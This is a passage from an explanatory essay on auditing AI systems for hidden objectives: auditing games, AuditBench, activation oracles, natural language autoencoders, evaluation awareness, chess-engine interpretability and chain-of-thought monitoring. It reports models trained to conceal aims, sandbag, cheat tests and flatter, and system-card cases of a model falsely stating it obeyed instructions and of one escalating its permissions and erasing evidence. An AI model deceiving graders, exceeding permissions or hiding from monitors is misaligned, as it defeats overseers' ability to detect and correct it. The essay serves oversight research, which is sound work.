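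Even on his figures, the unexplained share is too large for a clean scan. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Cammarata's claim is also only about a neuron's main job, and a network could do something important with the neuron's weaker activations. The claim doesn't settle Nanda's worry about neurons that are dangerous only in combination, either. Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers wanted to read such combinations.

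Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. After the revision, Head Topics reported that the findings remained unverified and had not been peer reviewed. Until the companion paper appears, other researchers can examine his neurons one at a time, but they cannot check how he arrived at 90%.

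## Checking whether an audit finds a problem nobody described

An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular problem has to guess what to test, and some problems stay hidden until someone guesses right. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor could confirm this habit in a minute by claiming to work at Anthropic and submitting a bad plan, but one who hadn't heard about it could talk to the model for a week without noticing anything.

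Google DeepMind's comparison of probes and autoencoders tested whether the tools could detect harmful intent, which the researchers had decided in advance to look for. An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem that nobody has described to them. One team plants a problem in a model, and other teams investigate without knowing what it is. The first team can then say who was right, which nobody can do in an ordinary audit.

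### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the secret aim of doing whatever a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that stands in for human judgement by grading answers during training, and it can have exploitable blind spots.

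*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the planting worked. The model was first trained on documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The model also began acting on listed biases that this training had left out, so it had apparently learned the general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

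Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all discovered the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover the aim.

The three teams' success may owe more to the training data than to reading the model's internals, since they had access to both and the fourth team had neither. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. When researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left those documents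 out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was in effect a complicated way to search for incriminating text. It would be of little help if a bad aim had emerged from training without any document describing it.

In a 2025 game about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), auditors who could only exchange text with the models also failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

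### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing tools on one model with one planted aim gives little evidence about which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and another encourages users to become emotionally attached to it.

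The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, either with example answers that did not reveal the behaviour or, more harshly, with both those examples and penalties for confessing. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

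The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
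|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many openings of documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual situations, without examining its internals. They need a second AI to do this at scale. When the auditor had to operate the tools itself, it did no better than with plain chat.

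Tools that read or altered activations helped on the easiest targets. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had the same milder training but had learned from demonstrations. For models that had the harsher training, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 percentage points if the models had learned from documents and 3.8 if they had learned from demonstrations. This is troubling because the harsher training penalised only what the models wrote, yet tools for reading activations also became less useful.

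No tool helped much with the hardest group, the models that had learned from demonstrations and undergone the harsher training. The average success rate was 22.2%, and the best tool beat plain chat by 2.1 points.

Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, because it showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the auditor a subject to ask about. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Two tools that only elicited text each raised it to 15.

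None of the tools for reading activations helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

A tool can also show the right evidence to an auditor that fails to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The autoencoder found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made audits worse, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted time on them. A better auditor might waste less time, so the results partly reflect the limits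 of Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the auditing.

### Asking the activations in plain language

An auditor who works from a list of features still has to do most of the interpretation. Activation oracles are meant to do some of it. The auditor enters activations from the suspect model and a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?", and the oracle generates an answer in words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried this on models that were keeping secrets. Some of the models had learned to help the user guess a word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. On another task, in which a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best text-only method,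 which was simply to have the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the oracle could reconstruct the text and guess the answer from it, as any reader might. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a reason the oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could get information from inside a model that wasn't in its prompt. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then used prompts containing only a name and asked the oracles for details such as the person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% without any oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles were therefore getting some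 information from inside the models, but they were wrong most of the time and gave answers even when they had little evidence.

A natural language autoencoder produces descriptions of a model's activations that an auditor can read without first asking a question or suggesting an answer. This is useful when nobody knows what to ask. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Descriptions score higher in training when the reconstruction is more accurate.

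Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on the same secretly trained model that the four teams investigated. The auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, and the autoencoder had trained only on generic text, with none of the documents about the fake Oxford paper. Anthropic reports that the agent, without access to the training data, identified the secret aim in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% using other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that connected it to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders found features for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that explained the chocolate.

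This is better evidence than the original game that a tool can find a hidden motive without finding the documents that caused it. A rate of 12% is low, but auditors can repeat an investigation. Twenty independent runs at that rate would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report. They would also produce about 18 wrong reports, so someone would have to work out which to believe, but confirming a motive is usually easier than discovering it.

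The result depended on choices that would be hard to make in a real audit. The researchers read a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded descriptions of individual biases, but none that mentioned reward models. The tool also helped the agent explain the odd behaviours it saw, but not find significantly more of them. And when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately, so the autoencoder added nothing.

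The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One description of a text about a rhyming rabbit wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Auditors can catch such mistakes by reading the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their autoencoders trained. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that under the same recipe, unsupported details increased with training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

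More training can make the tool less useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a dozen autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Every test score rose early on. Later, reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Information that helps reconstruct an activation is therefore not necessarily what an auditor needs.

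In the same study, a tool did well because the model it reads is weak. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essay, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. An overseer with a more capable assistant might not have needed the activations, but no such assistant exists when the system under audit is the most capable one available.

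Activations also don't seem to help much in predicting what a model would have done under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 comparison in which several tools for reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This limit is important because overseers often want to know how a model would behave if it had a better chance of getting away with something.

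### What developers have found before release

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and report safety test results. Anthropic's cards now include readings of the model's internals, and the published cases give some idea of what these readings add.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They then suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. This discovery makes the interpretation drawn from the autoencoder's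 descriptions convincing.

In another test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could have been a sign of planned deception. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions referred to deception only at the moment the model gave its answer, not beforehand. Circuit tracing also indicated that the model had already worked out 491 itself and relied on that more than on the tool. So these descriptions can make a suspicious act look less sinister, provided another method supports them.

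The model's behavior looks worse in the cases from Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever was grading the work. Bazzani and Mossing recount a second case, in which an early version found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, it removed the evidence to avoid detection.

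In all four cases the strange behaviour was visible from outside, and the tool helped to explain it. That is useful, especially when an innocent mistake and a deliberate trick look the same in a transcript, but an auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem they didn't suspect. A finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 comes closer to that. Researchers used the autoencoders to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's answer had mentioned grading, so someone reading those transcripts would have had no reason to examine them further.

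### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens behavioural tests because a model that behaves well in a test may behave well everywhere, or only when it recognises a test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can respond to any signal that it is in a test, two models with different aims may give exactly the same results in every test, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. To show that ordinary training could produce such a model, he made a small version of Llama comply perfectly when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and less reliably when it only implied one. Behavioural tests can still reveal bad behaviour when it occurs, but the theorem limits what an overseer may conclude from not seeing any.

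This problem has already arisen. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, murder or frame someone. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that the model had often said it was being tested, and had probably recognised the other tests without saying so.

Researchers tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* spends more than twenty pages on the model's internals, including how they changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes features that became active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. These features seemed to represent the staged quality of the scenario. When the researchers suppressed them by steering, the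 model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

The obvious explanation is that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although steering can also disrupt a model in other ways. Even the possibility was worth knowing about, and auditors could not have discovered it from the transcripts alone.

Natural language autoencoders offer a way to measure how often a model recognizes a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the autoencoder's description of any of them mentioned a test. They counted it as aware in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, according to Anthropic. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model never voiced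 any suspicion. In ordinary use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data, it was under 1%.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers changed the situation and looked at whether the readings changed too. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote prompts to sound more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone who had just run the experiment.

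The readings therefore track something real, but the percentages are useful only for comparison. On the blackmail scenario, measured awareness was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model said it suspected a test, mainly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long answer. Some of the 26% may also be harmless, since a model can recognise a famous benchmark by its format.

Later models seem to recognise tests more often. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Overseers can use these representations to spot when they shouldn't trust a clean result, but not to learn what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was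 real.

### Rare problems and reassuring numbers

False alarms accumulate quickly when a transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts from a completely unaware model would count as aware.

False alarms matter even more when the problem is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is real, and a detector catches 99% of real cases but also flags 1% of harmless ones. A million cases would then give these results:

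| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No problem | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or just under 1%. The detector is still useful because it narrows a million cases to about ten thousand and misses only one real problem. But an overseer who treated each alarm as a discovery would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and would probably soon start to ignore the alarms.

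Running the alarms through a second detector of the same quality would leave 98 real problems and about 100 false alarms, so roughly half the remaining alarms would be right. This works only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and two probes that read the same activations probably don't.

AuditBench can't measure how often a tool raises false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a hidden problem and the auditor gets ten guesses at each. A real audit might involve a model with no serious hidden problem, so an auditor who reports one in every model is no use.

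The opposite worry is how many problems a detector misses. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches every one of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Suppose an overseer wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. She needs a test that a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires *n* to be at least 2,995, so the detector would have to catch about 3,000 known cases without missing any. If it missed one, she would need about 4,700 cases in all to reach the same conclusion.

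No auditing benchmark is anywhere near that size. If a tool found the problem in all 56 AuditBench models, we could conclude only that its miss rate was probably below about 5%, even if we counted the models as independent. The models share 14 behaviours and one original model, so there are fewer than 56 independent cases. With 14, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 19%. Running the auditor 16 times on the same model measures how consistent the auditor is, but still tests it on only one problem.

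### When people choose what to hide

Even 3,000 planted cases would be reassuring only if real problems resembled them. The designers of an auditing game choose what to plant, and they have to be able to state the answer to judge who won, so every planted problem is one that people can already describe. Auditing games can therefore test how well a tool copes with scale and, to some extent, with concealment, but they barely test how well it copes with the concept problem.

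Planted problems may also be easier to find because researchers usually add them in a short burst of extra training on a narrow subject, which changes the model in a small and recognisable way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compared weights before and after such training and found that the changes in behaviour were concentrated in very few directions. An auditor who has both versions can examine those directions. A tendency that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread throughout the network, and the auditor might have no clean earlier version for comparison.

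The auditors in these games also know that there is something to find. In the test of natural language autoencoders, the agent was told to identify the cause of the model's misalignment. Real auditors may not know whether there is a problem, so they have to decide when to stop looking, and they may have to stop because the model is due for release.

Defenders of auditing games can reply that an easy test is still informative when tools fail it. If an auditor can't find a secret loyalty that researchers deliberately added, there is little reason to trust it to find one that nobody intended. AuditBench's results are useful in this way because every tool failed most of the time on its hardest group.

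Researchers can also make the planted problems more realistic. Karvonen and colleagues tested some secret-keeping models whose extra training data was 90% ordinary conversation, which was meant to make traces of the secret less obvious. Some planted problems may even be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, but a model with an accidental fault, like answering in Russian, may have had no such training.

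The best reply is that tools have also helped with problems nobody planted, including the mistranslated training data behind those Russian answers. But developers can't count the problems they missed, so a list of successes gives no miss rate. They could estimate it better by saving the readings from each pre-release audit. Whenever a serious problem emerged later, through a user's complaint or an investigation, independent reviewers could check whether the readings had shown it.

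## Trying the tools on systems that already surpass people in one field

AI systems that surpass people in a single field offer a better test of the concept problem than auditing games do, because these systems may have learned concepts that nobody planted and nobody knows. Researchers can search such a system for a concept that people lack, teach it to people, and measure whether their performance on the task improves.

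Chess is a convenient test case because centuries of recorded games give a fair picture of what players already know, and engines have played better than any human for decades. Goodfire makes a similar case for scientific models, which usually learn from measurements of the physical world, so researchers can check an interpretation of the model against evidence from outside it. A model that surpasses people at its task probably also has internal representations sophisticated enough to be a hard test for the tools.

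### Human ideas in a self-taught player

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in the network. They trained simple probes to detect concepts such as king safety, or whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Some concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the team programmed another 116. They tested each concept at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

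The probes could at least partly reconstruct many of these concepts from the trained network. They did much worse on the raw board position or on a network with random weights, so the concepts were not simply there in the input. The piece values implied by AlphaZero's judgements were also close to the ones beginners learn.

The probes' mistakes were also informative. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. In the 12 cases where it most overestimated White's prospects, White could capture Black's queen in an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network had already accounted for the capture, while Stockfish handles such exchanges in a separate search.

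Most of what the researchers could read in AlphaZero was in the first half of the network. An automatic method found many more patterns in the later layers, most of which remain unexplained. A few human concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, became easier to read as AlphaZero improved and then harder again. This fits the prediction that readability rises at first and then falls once a system passes human level. But a probe for Stockfish's rather crude formula would also do worse if AlphaZero had found a better way to measure threats.

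Different training runs also led to different preferences. In one common opening, two of four runs strongly favoured one reply for Black and the other two strongly favoured another, although many experts consider the replies equally good. A concept that researchers find in one run may therefore be missing from another.

### Thirteen concepts and four grandmasters

Several of the same researchers then looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. Any idea that explained the difference was probably one AlphaZero had learned late in training.

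When AlphaZero considers a move, it searches through possible continuations, prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step *t* of the preferred line (*z*⁺) and of a rejected line (*z*⁻). They then looked for a direction *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

while keeping the entries of *v* as small as possible in total, which leaves most of them at zero. Such a direction stands for something that the preferred line has more of throughout. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids. Neither version needs a person to name the concept first.

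This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

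The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced activations in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

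In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, where a black pawn could drive it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can come out ahead by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is usually a terrible trade. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever.

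Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
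|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published paper prints the last player's second score as 7 out of 15, but the improvement it reports for him fits 16, as does the percentage in the preprint.)

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that match their counts give about 0.3 or more. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper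 suggests.

It is also unclear what the players learned. The researchers trained the AI student on random positions as a comparison, but they had no comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. Having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions would help settle the question.

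The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* claimed that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study can't support a claim that broad, because the researchers filtered out any concept they couldn't teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The 97.6% rejection rate doesn't measure how much is unteachable, since many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position. But if AlphaZero has ideas that nobody could learn from a few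 examples, this filter would have removed them.

### Looking for a plan in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open chess engine that anyone can examine. Like AlphaZero, on which it is modelled, it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and asked whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself.

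The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. Each had a single best line consisting of a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the square where the follow-up would land mattered to the choice of first move.

The researchers changed the position slightly, ran the network on it, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position. Copying the follow-up move's square at a middle layer lowered the odds of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they excluded the squares with an obvious influence and copied the most influential of the remaining 61 in each puzzle. The average effect was smaller, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

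They also found a part of the network that seems to carry information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, seriously impaired the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify where the follow-up would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

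This is unusually good evidence that a network plans, because two kinds of intervention and a properly controlled probe all support that conclusion. But it doesn't test the concept problem, because every chess player thinks ahead, and without its search the network plays at roughly grandmaster level, not above it. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim to know the exact method the network uses.

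In later work on the same engine, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead experiments on puzzles it describes as forgotten, and argues that the network's learned habits can override its look-ahead. An overseer could similarly find a mechanism that checks whether an action is safe without having shown that the check decides what the system does.

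### What biologists have read from their models

Goodfire reports recovering a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on DNA sequences. Biologists worked out that tree long before Evo 2 existed, so this is a rediscovery. Lius's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* describes another rediscovery, by Bonnie Berger's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group used sparse autoencoders on protein models and found features that indicate which family a protein belongs to and what it does.

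Rediscovering known biology lets biologists check their tools, as the lettered grid let microscopists check theirs. But biologists recognise the tree of life in Evo 2 because they already knew it. A pattern that corresponded to something no biologist had thought of might look much like the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers, and nobody could tell at a glance whether it was a discovery or noise.

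A result from August 2026 comes closer to a discovery. *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (Stowers Institute for Medical Research, 2026) describes PISA, a tool built by Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory that traces a model's prediction at one position in the genome back to every letter of DNA that influenced it. Her team used it to identify sequences that position nucleosomes, the spools that DNA winds around. Unexpectedly, the same sequences marked the edges of much larger folded regions, which biologists normally locate with expensive experiments.

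The same project shows why such a finding needs checking outside the model. PISA also revealed a technical bias in the laboratory data, which the model had learned as accurately as the biology. The team could remove the bias because they recognised it. The most direct check on the folded regions would be to edit the sequences in living cells and see whether the regions' edges move. Zeitlinger presents the tool as a way to generate hypotheses for such experiments.

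### New ideas or new priorities

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, people can acquire at least some ideas from a system that outplays them, even when nobody can put those ideas into words. This counts against the strongest form of the concept premise, and it is much better evidence than an analogy with microscopes.

But AlphaZero's ideas may not have been very foreign. Schut and colleagues say that players already knew the elements of the concept behind the queen sacrifice, and that the combination was new. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it prioritizes in a given position. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

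That kind of difference could mislead an overseer. Suppose a system has clear features for "the user asked for this" and "this will hurt someone", and both mean what people think they mean. An overseer who recognised both might conclude that she understood the system, and miss that it gives the second far less weight than she would. To notice this, she would have to see how the two features combine in a decision, as Anthropic's researchers did with Dallas and Texas.

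She would also need to do better than the grandmasters, who were among the best players alive and spent a long time on each puzzle but still got more than half of the final ones wrong. The study does not estimate how many other concepts AlphaZero has that people lack.

### Nobody to mislead

These results provide little evidence about the strategic problem. Nobody penalised AlphaZero for the concepts researchers found in it, and its training did not reward unreadable plans. Evo 2 likewise gets no reward for hiding its representation of the tree of life from biologists.

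In these fields, people can also check a tool's reading against evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Players can play out a position, and biologists can run an experiment. Overseers often have no such evidence when they use a tool to judge whether an AI system would behave well if it thought nobody was watching.

Researchers could still use chess to study the strategic problem. Jenner and colleagues suggest using networks like Leela to study some of the risks of systems that learn to plan. Researchers could keep training the network to win while penalising it whenever a probe could read its next planned move. If the probe's accuracy fell towards that of the untrained copy but the network went on solving the same puzzles, it would probably be planning somewhere the probe could no longer read. Researchers could then check whether copying activations between positions still revealed the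 plan. The outcome would be easier to judge than with a language model, because solving those puzzles seems to require looking ahead.

### Whether people can keep up

In his 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter fears that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge that no longer fits human concepts. He distinguishes this from interpretability because he is asking whether people will understand what these systems produce, however much they learn about the systems' internals. If AI scientists mostly communicate with one another in terms they have developed themselves, many of their discoveries may be useless to us because no laboratory or regulator can act on them.

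Chess players already trust engine moves that they can't explain. Carter thinks this problem could be worse in science, because an AI system might replace the concepts that a whole field relies on, whereas a chess engine can't change the rules of chess. Germ theory replaced concepts that medicine relied on, but doctors had decades to adjust.

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer offer a more hopeful view in *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026). They imagine aliens arriving with answers to all our scientific questions, and argue that scientists would have more to do, because people would have to learn what the aliens knew, in stages and perhaps over generations. They also point to chess, where players now use engines as coaches and more people play than ever.

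The two sides agree more than they seem to. Carter writes that engines have made today's top grandmasters stronger than any before them, and Kempes and Krakauer concede that some alien knowledge might not overlap with ours. They disagree mainly about pace. Learning over generations may be fast enough for science, but not for an overseer who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

Some machine knowledge may also contain no principle that anyone could learn. Chess programmers have checked every possibility in positions with only a few pieces left and built databases that give the best move in each. Some of the forced wins take dozens of moves, and strong players can see no principle behind them. A more intelligent reader might not find one either, since the only explanation of a move may be that every alternative turns out worse.

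People can use these databases safely without understanding the moves, because anyone can recognise checkmate. If an AI system proposed a plan for a power grid or a drug, overseers might not be able to tell a good outcome from a bad one until it was too late to stop the plan.

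## Monitoring a system with a less capable monitor

An overseer who can't judge a finished plan may still learn something by watching the system make it. A bank's auditor who reads traders' messages can catch them agreeing to hide a loss, even if she is no better at trading than they are. Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they act, mostly in ordinary language. A less capable monitor might spot a bad intention in that text even if it couldn't have produced the plan itself.

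*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the case for monitoring a model's chain of thought and describes the limits of doing so. Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. When an automated monitor flags something suspicious, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

Early experiments, including one that OpenAI published in early 2025, used less capable language models as monitors, with instructions but no special training. Models that cheated often said so in their reasoning, for example by writing "Let's hack", so a monitor that read the reasoning could catch more cheating than one that saw only their actions. Those models are long out of date, but the practice caught on. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that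 OpenAI uses such monitors to detect cheating and other misbehaviour in its leading models and in the agents it runs internally.

An apparent loss of monitorability is worth checking for this kind of error before anyone concludes that a model has learned to hide.

A model may write incriminating things in its chain of thought because developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. They don't reward the chain of thought for looking helpful or harmless, so it can contain things the model has learned in training to keep out of its answers.

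### Why hard problems end up on the page

A model may write its reasoning down out of habit, or because it can't solve the problem any other way. Overseers can rely more on the second reason, since a model can lose a habit.

The argument that some problems require a model to write text depends on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. When the model processes a new token, it can use its activations for earlier tokens, but information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that appears in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as text and then reads that text as input.

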